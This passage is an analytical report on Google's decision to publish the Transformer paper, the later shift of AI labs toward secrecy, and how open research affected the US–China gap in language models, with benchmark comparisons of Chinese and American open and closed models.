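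If Google had kept the Transformer to itself, it could have built GPT. Its researchers had developed an early form of pre-training in 2015 and the decoder-only Transformer by early 2018, and they trained BERT the same year. Google would have had every main ingredient of GPT, although it might have chosen to build something more like BERT. Facebook had the public design closest to the Transformer. OpenAI had the clearest plan for next-token prediction and would have lacked only a suitable network, which it might have made from Facebook's code or from an LSTM with attention.

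The evidence therefore most strongly supports a delay for the large GPT models, of a few months to a few years, and it is quite possible that another company would have built them first. If Google had kept the Transformer secret, the order in which Google, Facebook and OpenAI got there would probably have changed. But all three are American, so the first large language models would still most likely have come from the United States.

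## Why did Google publish the paper, and why do laboratories now publish less?

By early 2018 Google had the main ingredients of GPT and had published all of them. Publishing such work was routine in 2017, though it looks strange now that OpenAI has built a rival business on those papers. Google encouraged its researchers to publish, and the product that stood to gain most from the Transformer was Google Translate, a free service.

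### A company that hired academics

*Meet the $4 Billion AI Superstars That Google Lost* (2023), an article about the Transformer's inventors, found "nothing unusual" in Google's decision to share the discovery. The team experimented for about five months and wrote up the results without realising how much they would matter.

Google's founders met as doctoral students at Stanford, and one of them, Sergey Brin, traces the company's interest in basic research to that background. In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford in December 2025, Brin recalled that Google hired many people with PhDs, including staff from the computer maker DEC, which had some of the best research laboratories of the time. Such researchers build their reputations on papers, so an employer that forbids publication has to offer them something else. The Washington Post reported in *Google shared AI knowledge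 with the world until ChatGPT caught up* (May 2023) that many scientists had joined Google on the promise that they could keep taking part in the wider discussion of their field. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had run his department "like a university".

Google also got free help with its own tools. The public code for the Transformer ran on TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, so people who tried the design also learned TensorFlow. Some of them improved the design, including the inventors of rotary position embeddings in Shenzhen. Brian Kihoon Lee, a researcher who lost his job at Google in January 2023, wrote that publishing broadly helps the whole field grow. That growth suited Google, which earned most of its revenue from search advertising and whose products all stood to benefit from better AI.

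Google also had no obvious product to protect. Uszkoreit presented the Transformer in August 2017 as an advance in language understanding and supported this with translation scores. Illia Polosukhin, another of the eight authors, told CNBC in an interview carried by the Texas station NBC DFW that Google began using Transformers in Translate in 2018 and that the improvement was "massive". But a competitor with equally good translations would have cost Google little revenue.

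These are all reasons for Google's general habit of publishing, and it probably never weighed the Transformer paper separately. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI's Scientific Ethos and the Moat That Wouldn't Hold* goes further, arguing that the norms of AI research prevent any one firm from keeping knowledge to itself for long, with the Transformer as the clearest case. Google did follow those norms in 2017, when it had very little to lose by doing so, but they had weakened by 2023, when both Google and OpenAI set them aside within months of ChatGPT's success.

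### The patent

Google protected the design with patents. It filed a provisional application on 23 May 2017, 20 days before the paper appeared, and an international application exactly a year later. The US patent office granted patent 10,452,978 on 22 October 2019, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Ashish Teku Vaswani*, a list of that inventor's patents. A second patent from the same application, number 10,719,764, followed in July 2020 (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks*, 2020). It lists all eight of the paper's authors as inventors and Google as the owner.

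A patent owner must describe the invention publicly. In return, the owner can stop others from making, using or selling it for 20 years from the full application, in this case until about May 2038. By contrast, a company that keeps a method secret cannot stop a rival who discovers it independently from using it, and by 2017 Facebook was already close to the Transformer. Because Google filed before publishing the paper, it could still seek patents in Europe, where an inventor's own earlier publication normally rules one out.

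But a patent applies only in the country that grants it. Google's American patents might give it a claim against a company that trains models in California, but not against one that trains and sells them only in China. If Google had enforced its patents strictly, its American rivals would have suffered first.

The original patents also probably do not cover GPT. Shazeer and colleagues' patent abstract describes a system with an encoder, which GPT lacks, and a product infringes a patent claim only if it contains every element of it. Google later obtained separate patents on "decoder-only" networks. Trea's *Ryan Sepassi* lists one from 17 January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, and another from January 2024. Patent Leaderboard's *Etienne Pot* lists a third from July 2025. Sepassi and Pot worked on the paper about generating Wikipedia articles, in which Google introduced the decoder-only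 Transformer.

Google does not appear to have sued anyone over these patents, and it has long presented its patents as mainly defensive. Google's *Reforming the patent system to support American innovation* describes the company as one of the first to promise not to sue users or developers of open-source software over certain patents unless they attack first. The promise covers only the patents Google lists, and GPT-4 is not open-source software. In *Written Testimony of Ms. Laura Sheridan* (2023), Google's head of patent policy told a Senate subcommittee that the company held more than 62,000 patents worldwide and sought protection for many AI inventions. A collection of that size discourages other companies from suing Google, because Google could sue them back.

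Google may still enforce the patents. Alexis Cohen, an intellectual property lawyer, writes in Bloomberg Government's *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn't Started—But It's Coming Fast* (2026) that in 2025 the US granted more than 32,000 patents in the class that includes neural networks, but only 53 new district court lawsuits involved patents in that class. She expects many more suits within a few years, as happened with smartphones.

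### The paper or the slow follow-up

Google's managers later saw that the papers had helped a competitor. Dean told his staff at a meeting in February 2023 that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its research, according to two people who knew what he said.

At NeurIPS 2025, an AI conference, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was asked whether the company regretted publishing the Transformer paper. The question came from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who had worked under him at Google. Jacobs, who moderated the discussion, reports in *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation* that Dean answered "No". His answer is weak evidence, because he could hardly have called Google's most famous paper a mistake in front of an audience of researchers.

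Brin's remarks at Stanford the same month carry more weight because he was admitting a failure. He said that Google "for sure messed up" after the paper by underinvesting and not taking the design seriously enough. Google did not scale up the computing for the design, and it was "too scared" to give people a chatbot because chatbots say dumb things. OpenAI "ran with it", which he called a "super smart insight". He did not list publishing the paper among the mistakes.

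The dates support him. Almost five and a half years passed between the paper and ChatGPT. Throughout that time Google had the design, much of the team behind it, its own AI chips and some of the world's largest data centres. Publication allowed OpenAI to compete, but it does not explain why Google failed to release such a product first.

Former insiders disagree about the reason. Polosukhin said that OpenAI had very little to lose, whereas an inappropriate answer from a large public company's chatbot would have made the news. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and left Google in 2022, rejected caution as the explanation. In the week he was launching a rival chatbot, he told the Washington Post that Google had been unwilling to undermine its existing revenue and business models. Both accounts could be true, since bad answers would have hurt Google's reputation, and a useful chatbot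 might have drawn people away from search advertisements.

Keeping the design secret might have gained Google anything from a few months to a few years, but the extra time would have helped only if Google had used it to build a product. The success of OpenAI's ChatGPT pushed Google's executives to declare a "code red" in December 2022, shortly after the chatbot appeared. Without that rival, Google might have moved even more slowly. Its slow follow-up therefore seems to have hurt Google more than publishing the paper did, although OpenAI would have been a weaker competitor without the paper.

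Google has since caught up and fallen behind again. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reported that Gemini 3 outperformed every rival in late 2025, and that OpenAI then declared a code red of its own. By August 2026, Google's best released model ranked behind models from several American companies and one or two Chinese ones. An engineer at Google DeepMind, which now does most of Google's AI research, blamed the company's failure to prioritize coding in the summer of 2025, when it was preoccupied with search traffic and with beating OpenAI at chat. Google had tightened its publication rules well before this second setback, but that did not protect it from the consequences of choosing the wrong priorities.

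Google's gains from publishing are harder to measure. Brin credited Google's recovery to its long history of research on neural networks, its chips and its data centres, all of which it would have had without publishing the Transformer. The two clearest gains are the improvements that outsiders made to the Transformer's design, and the pre-training method that Google's BERT shared with GPT-1. Neither has a monetary value that can be compared with the success of ChatGPT.

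### Where the eight authors went

All eight authors had left Google by 2024, though Noam Shazeer returned that year.

| Author | After the paper |
|---|---|
| Ashish Vaswani | Co-founded Adept, then Essential AI |
| Niki Parmar | Co-founded the same two companies, then joined Anthropic |
| Noam Shazeer | Co-founded Character.AI, returned to Google in 2024, joined OpenAI in 2026 |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Co-founded Inceptive, which designs medicines with AI |
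| Llion Jones | Co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo |
| Aidan Gomez | Co-founded Cohere in Toronto |
| Łukasz Kaiser | Joined OpenAI |
| Illia Polosukhin | Co-founded Near |

Polosukhin was the first to leave, in 2017. He called Google's research department "an amazing environment" for learning, but implied that it was the wrong place for people who wanted to move fast. According to the Washington Post, other researchers left around 2022 because Google would not take steps they thought were obvious, such as adding a chatbot to search. Publication made these people famous and probably helped them raise money, but it does not seem to be why they left.

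The eight researchers who wrote "Attention Is All You Need" also spread the knowledge behind it when they changed jobs. Most left Google for competing companies, but much of the benefit stayed in the United States. Gomez and Jones took their knowledge to Canada and Japan, and none of the eight went to a Chinese laboratory.

### How the laboratories closed

OpenAI began to withhold its work before Google did. Its charter, published in April 2018, two months before GPT-1, predicted that safety and security concerns would lead the lab to publish less. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2 with a paper but released only a small version, with 124 million weights, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released two larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The method was public from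 the start, but the staged release delayed access to the full model's weights by nine months.

With GPT-3, OpenAI stopped releasing the weights. It published a detailed paper in May 2020, and in June it opened a service that let customers send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and receive its output. OpenAI argued that the service would help pay for its research and would let it cut off anyone who misused the model. Other laboratories could still read how OpenAI had built GPT-3, and several copied the design.

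Google changed its policy in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. Dean told his staff at a meeting that they could share papers only after the company had turned the work into products. Approval had already become harder in December for researchers working on language models, and one former employee described repeated, intense reviews by senior staff. Many at the meeting welcomed the change, and one employee said that "OpenAI was beating us at our own game." Others worried that competitors would publish the same discoveries first, or that managers would use the reviews to suppress awkward findings. Lee compared the change to a move from peacetime to wartime, when it also matters "how much your competitors' slice of the pie is growing."

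The next month OpenAI withheld the method as well. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives test results and discusses risks, but omits the model's size, architecture, training data, hardware and compute, citing competition and safety. According to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly. If AI is going to become extremely powerful, he argued, "it just does not make sense to open-source". He also said that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition. So by OpenAI's own account, competition was the main reason for withholding details of GPT-4, unlike with GPT-2.

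DeepMind tightened its rules further. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report about a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers. Researchers found it harder to publish work that revealed valuable techniques or exposed weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing.

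Either of Google's rules would only have delayed the Transformer paper. If the company had waited until Translate used the design, the paper would have come out in 2018. A six-month embargo would have moved it from June to December 2017. OpenAI finished GPT-1 within a year of the paper, so even the shorter delay might have set GPT-1 back by several months. But a reviewer in 2017 would first have had to recognise a paper about translation as strategically sensitive, and even the people who wrote it did not foresee GPT.

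### What the four largest developers disclose

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta now publish more about how their models behave than about how they build them. Anthropic, for example, issues long "system cards" that report a model's test results and safety problems, but it has not published the size or architecture of any Claude model. OpenAI has disclosed little about how it builds its flagship models from GPT-4 onward, although it described gpt-oss in detail.

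Google publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models but keeps Gemini's weights private. Its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes the model as a mixture-of-experts Transformer but does not give the number of weights or experts. A competitor would learn almost nothing from that description, because most leading developers already used the same design.

Meta was the most open of the four in 2024. Its paper on Llama 3 gives the number of layers in the largest model (126), the amount of training text (15.6 trillion tokens) and many details of the training process. Meta still withheld the training data and code.

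### Researchers leaving DeepMind

If researchers value the freedom to publish, a company that restricts it should find them harder to hire and keep. In August 2026 Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff, gave Fortune figures that seem to fit this prediction. They cover 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies.

In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. In 2022–23 it accounted for 49% of such hiring across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions.

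Some researchers probably did leave for this reason. The Washington Post had reported in 2023 that a group of them quit Google over the limits on publishing. But the decline coincided with several other changes. Current and former staff told Nolan about large offers from competitors, low morale, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. DeepMind's share of hiring would also have fallen simply because its rivals grew faster. Since 2022 DeepMind's research and engineering staff has grown by 27% a year, compared with 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic, which both started from a much smaller base.

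The best evidence that publication rules were not the main reason people left DeepMind is where they went. Of those who left in the previous 12 months, 25% joined Anthropic and 14% joined OpenAI, neither of which publishes the design of its best models. Another 21% joined Meta, but Meta hired only three people for every one it lost in 2025, while Anthropic hired 22 for every one it lost. Someone who mainly wanted to publish would have had little reason to choose Anthropic.

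Isolating the effect of the rules would require comparing researchers whose papers fell under the embargo with similar colleagues whose papers did not. Even that might not be enough, because DeepMind was moving people from open-ended science to Gemini at the same time as it restricted publication. One former engineer said that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google."

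## Did open research help China as much as the United States?

Chinese researchers could read the Transformer paper and download the code as soon as Google released them, and they have built on American research ever since. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were roughly three to eight months behind the best American ones, depending on the test. Both countries had the same papers, and American companies stayed ahead mainly because they had more chips and money to put the research into practice.

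### From BERT to DeepSeek

Baidu, China's main search company, based its work on BERT, Google's 2018 model. In April 2019 it published ERNIE, which had the same structure as the smaller of Google's two BERT models but was trained to fill in different blanks. In training, the Chinese version of BERT hid single characters. A network that sees the first and last characters of 哈尔滨, the city of Harbin, can fill in the middle one without learning anything about the city. ERNIE hid whole names and phrases, so the network had to use the rest of the sentence. It beat BERT on five Chinese language tasks, and Baidu released ERNIE's code and weights.

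Chinese laboratories followed GPT-3 almost as quickly. In April 2021, 11 months after OpenAI's paper, a team led by Huawei described PanGu-α, a model with 200 billion weights, slightly more than GPT-3 had. The team could copy the design from the paper, but it trained PanGu-α on only about 40 billion tokens, compared with GPT-3's 300 billion. At six operations per weight per token, the training used about 15% of GPT-3's compute.

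Meta's Llama was the next starting point. In 2023, Alibaba built its first Qwen models and DeepSeek built its first general language model using most of Llama's design, though both trained their own weights. The design they reused included rotary position embeddings, which Meta had taken from a company in Shenzhen.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights in a mixture-of-experts design and uses 37 billion of them for each token. It uses the Transformer and SwiGLU, both from Google, and was trained to predict more than one token ahead, a method adapted from a Meta paper. To save memory and time, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit number format that Nvidia, Arm and Intel had proposed in 2022.

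DeepSeek added important methods of its own. One was multi-head latent attention, which it published earlier in 2024 and used in V3. With V3's 128 heads, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer while generating text. V3 compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one list of 512 numbers and stores another 64 for position, about a fifty-seventh as many in total.

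In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 that reasons at length before answering. Its training method, GRPO, simplifies PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI published in 2017. PPO trains a second network to estimate how well the model should be expected to do. GRPO instead has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's:

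Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and Aᵢ sets how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. If one answer out of four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Aᵢ is then +1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. DeepSeek trained an experimental version only in this way, and its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

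DeepSeek also used American weights directly. It had R1 write about 800,000 examples, then fine-tuned two Llama models and four Qwen models on them. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. This produced six small reasoning models, two of which used pre-training that Meta had paid for.

### Kimi K3

The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced its largest model in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) calls it the first open model with 2.8 trillion weights. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which examined the released configuration, reports that K3 has 896 experts, runs 16 of them at a time and uses 104 billion weights per token. Of its 93 layers, 24 use a variant of DeepSeek's latent attention. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a memory of fixed size, as the recurrent networks before the Transformer did:

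Sₜ = (I − β k kᵀ) Diag(α) Sₜ₋₁ + β k vᵀ

S is the memory, a table of numbers, and k and v are the current token's key and value. The numbers in α make older content fade. The term in brackets then erases part of what the memory holds under the key k, and the last term writes the new value there. Suppose the memory returns 5 for some key and the new value is 8. With β at 0.5 and no fading, the memory will return 6.5 afterwards. Because S never grows, each new token takes the same amount of computation in these layers after a million tokens as after ten.

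The method extends Gated DeltaNet, which researchers at MIT and Nvidia published in December 2024. Moonshot's main change was to let different parts of the memory fade at different rates. Moonshot says this and its other changes made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for its previous model. K3 combines the American design and Moonshot's modification with an attention method from DeepSeek, and all three are public.

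### Why American companies stayed ahead

A published method is most useful to whoever can run it at the largest scale, particularly if the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, before most other companies would have spent that much on a language model. It then had two years to learn from customers before it released ChatGPT. Baidu presented its competing chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023.

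By then Chinese companies had trouble buying the best chips. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with the 2022 rules. Training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta reported for its largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

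The shortage also limits how many people a company can serve. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after K3's launch because it had run out of computing capacity. Releasing the weights let other companies run K3 on their own chips, which partly made up for the lack of hardware.

Most American laboratories could raise capital more easily than Chinese ones. According to Caixin Global's (2026) summary, Stanford's AI Index 2026 put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion and counted 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China. The previous edition put American private investment in 2024 at nearly 12 times China's. These investment figures understate Chinese spending because they leave out state funds and what large companies spend from their own profits. Interconnects' *My bets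 on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term contest between open and closed models as more a question of economics than of ability, since revenue pays for the next round of investment.

American companies also drew on Chinese talent. MacroPolo, an American think-tank, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top fifth, 47% had earned their first degree in China, but only 28% worked in China and 42% worked in the United States. Researchers who move take unpublished know-how with them, as well as what is in the papers.

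Open research probably helped the United States more until about 2023, because American companies were the first to apply it at great scale. It is harder to judge which country benefited more after that, because OpenAI and Google began to withhold their methods while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot kept publishing, and Chinese companies had more to gain from shared ways of saving compute. No one can observe how large the gap between the two countries would have been if neither had published.

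### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between Chinese and American models in months. If a Chinese model released in June matches the best American model's score from the previous December, it is six months behind. Almost all the leading open-weight models are now Chinese, and almost all the leading closed models are American, so comparing open and closed models measures much the same gap.

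Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single index. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing centre, uses its own tests, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports one of its results. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers only skills useful for cyberattacks. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

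| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested by CAISI in April 2026 | about 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber skills, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
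| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The GLM models come from Z.ai, another Chinese start-up. In its full assessment, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 had a longer lag overall than in cyber skills. Its overall performance was similar to that of GPT-5.2, a model six months older.

These numbers depend a good deal on the date of measurement. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Twenty-nine days later, the lag had grown to 93 days, and it will keep growing until someone releases a better open model. A comparison made just after a Chinese release therefore makes China look closer than one made just before.

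Scores shift in the same way. In October, Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) noted that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 between the two reports.

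The choice of tests matters even more. Models can score higher on public tests because developers prepared for them or because the questions ended up in the training data. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models are four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers have not seen. Its data are patchy, and the private results may exaggerate the gap because testers often keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes set the models up badly.

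Figures from Amazon (2026) show a similar difference for Kimi K3.1 Pro. On DeepSWE, a coding test, Kimi scored 77.9% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3%. On coding tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which Amazon kept out of its training data, Kimi scored 58.6% and Opus scored 85.3%. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and chose the tasks, but a reversal of that size is hard to explain by bias alone.

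### Cyber skills and the July estimate

AISI based its estimate on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, hence the estimate of four months. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model five months older.

The other test is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. AISI trusts this comparison less because AISI has fewer simulations than short tasks, and a model that stops halfway may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. A run cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

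AISI measured gaps of six to ten months in 2025, so the newer figure suggests open models were catching up. But that figure compares GLM-5.2 with American models from February and earlier. In April two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest advances in cyber skills AISI had ever recorded, and no open model had matched them.

Kimi K3 did not match the best American models either. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. When tested on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, the best models could take full control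 in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none.

K3's launch had given a very different impression a few days earlier. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models at building web pages, in a ranking based on users' votes. Both findings can be correct. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found K3 at or near the top in several kinds of coding but 92 rating points behind Claude Fable 5 in professional work graded by experts. On the usual chess-style scale, Fable would win about 63% of direct comparisons.

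American companies still have the best models, by a margin of months, and that margin may widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and an American crackdown on distillation.

### American open-weight models

The United States once led in downloadable models too. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the best closed models when it was released in July 2024. Chinese companies took the lead within a year, and American companies then began to release more downloadable models. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025. The start-up Arcee AI released Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion weights, in January 2026 (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*).

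Western releases of open models picked up in the autumn. Capelouto (2026), in *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear*, counted several in one week of October. One was Beam, from the New York start-up Reflection AI, which already had agreements with several US government agencies. Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, presents Beam as a rival to the Chinese models. Amazon released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion weights, on 1 December.

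Amazon's results can be used to compare the main American and Chinese models. All figures are percentages of tasks solved. The second test consists of scientific work done through a computer's command line.

| Model | Developer | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench Science | Amazon's private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | Amazon, US | 74.2 | 21.3 | 65.4 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab, US | 67.3 | 2.9 | 51.3 |
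| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | 56.6 | 1.0 | 28.1 |
| Beam | Reflection AI, US | 42.0 | 1.0 | 26.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 77.9 | 35.7 | 58.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai, China | 69.5 | 5.7 | 44.3 |
| Opus 5.5 (closed) | Anthropic, US | 71.3 | 61.2 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | OpenAI, US | 71.2 | 67.9 | 80.8 |

Ergo is the best American open model on all three tests but beats Kimi only on Amazon's own tasks. Amazon most wanted its model to do these tasks well, so Ergo's advantage on them may not carry over to other companies. Ergo places lower in outside rankings. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that it placed fourth among open models and 32nd overall on one index of multi-step tasks, just four points ahead of Inkling 2 Small. Raschka put Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier, which leaves the best American open model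 about three months behind the best Chinese one.

### Who uses Chinese models

Most figures on worldwide use cover only part of the market. Sun Zhanqing (2026), in *美国AI“开源”转向，背后是一场应对中国崛起的“双轨竞争*, writes that by September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen had passed Llama in downloads from Hugging Face. Downloads are a crude measure of use, because automated systems may download the same model thousands of times, while a company that downloads it once can serve millions of people. The count also excludes closed models.

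Mozilla's report uses traffic data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to whichever model they choose. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that handled the most text there had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. That month DeepSeek also passed Google in the number of requests, after Google had led for 51 weeks. But developers choose OpenRouter to switch between models and compare prices, which favours cheap open models. Its figures also exclude people who use ChatGPT and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

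A survey in the same report avoids this bias, though it doesn't separate models by country. Of the developers who responded, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach finished products, which Mozilla blames more on poor tools for running them than on the quality of the models.

China therefore probably leads in the use of downloadable models, but nobody has shown that it leads in the use of AI overall. This supports Delangue's warning that American developers were turning to Chinese models because they lacked good American open ones, at least for developers who want to have their own copy of the weights.

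### Research, and the models that scientists choose

A lead in research could mean publishing more or making the discoveries that others build on. China is ahead on the first measure, with 41% of top papers according to Caixin Global's summary of the AI Index. The United States was well ahead on the second in Barnett's catalogue of published methods.

Scientists' choice of tools is a third, less direct sign. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched the full text of 21.3 million papers for the names of language models. Many names are ambiguous ("llama" is also an animal, and "solar" usually refers to the sun), and many papers mention a model without using it. Dunivin checked a language model's labels against 150 passages labelled by people, then had it label 1,500 passages for each of these two problems and trained smaller programs on the results. The program for detecting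 use was right 89% of the time. A third program removed statements that only disclosed ChatGPT's help with writing the paper.

This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. About 40% used models from a single family, such as GPT or Qwen. These are the most revealing because the researchers had to choose one family, while papers that compare several tend to include whatever is well known.

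| Family | Share of single-family papers, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT (closed models) | 44.2% |
| Qwen | 22.0% |
| Llama | 8.6% |
| Gemini | 6.2% |
| Claude | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% |
| Gemma | 1.9% |
| gpt-oss | 0.7% |

GPT's share had been 80.9% in 2023. Open-weight models reached 44.0% in 2026, and Chinese models made up 60.5% of that, or about 27% of all single-family papers. The American families in the table add up to nearly two thirds, so American models still led in science, but by far less than three years earlier.

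Much of the change took place in China. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimated that a paper with a first or last author at a Chinese institution had a 37.1% chance of using a Chinese open model in 2026, compared with 9.2% for a paper with no visible link to China. For other open models, the chances were 15.0% for papers in the first group and 18.5% for those in the second. A general preference for openness would therefore not explain why Chinese scientists chose Chinese models. Use of Chinese open models also rose sharply among papers with no visible link to China, from 0.3% in 2023 to 9.2% in 2026.

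These estimates are based on incomplete data. Dunivin could find an author's country for only about 40% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. In the papers with known countries, the share of open models was 35.8% instead of 44.0%. If the missing papers are mostly Chinese, Qwen's use is even more concentrated in China than it appears. Papers also take months to publish, so the 2026 figures partly reflect choices researchers made in 2025.

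### Whether export controls made China more open

Chinese companies might have adopted open release because the United States limited their access to chips. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this in policy documents, model releases, scientific papers, American patents and activity on GitHub, the main website for sharing code.

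For their central test, the team counted weekly forks, the copies that developers make of other people's projects on GitHub. They looked at the five weeks around each of four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip factories, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They compared China with the United States, and language-model projects with other software. After the events, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the Chinese group and by 0.012 in the American one. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra fork per project every eight weeks, and it was largest around the export controls.

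However, the team did not know where the developers were and guessed from the time of day. They assigned forks made up to hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub records time in UTC, so the Chinese group would cover 18 hours of the day, including the whole European working day and the morning in New York. Even if interest in language models rose equally everywhere, this group would show the larger increase. The longer window alone would account for a ratio of three to one. The measured ratio is about twelve to one, but the window also includes the working day in India and Europe, which have many developers.

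The image generator Stable Diffusion came out 13 days after the CHIPS Act became law, and DeepSeek released V3 just over three weeks after the December 2024 controls. Either release could have set off a wave of copying for reasons unrelated to chips. The comparison with other software accounts for general growth on GitHub, but not for a surge of interest in AI.

Jin and colleagues also found more Chinese papers on saving compute after 2022. They compared numbers of papers, not shares, so part of that rise may reflect the growth of Chinese AI research. They describe their results as associations, and the data do not establish cause. A stronger test would need developers' real locations and a comparison between Chinese companies that lost access to chips and similar ones that did not.

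Jin's team has stronger evidence on where Chinese models spread. Researchers at American companies openly use them in papers, but the models rarely appear in American patents, although Llama, ChatGPT and Claude often do. The team suspects that companies' lawyers prefer to leave Chinese models out. If so, patents understate how much American businesses rely on them.

China's government had its own reasons to favour openness. Its "Internet Plus" strategy encouraged open collaboration in 2015, seven years before the first broad chip controls, which may have strengthened that policy.

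## What limits on open release has the United States adopted or considered?

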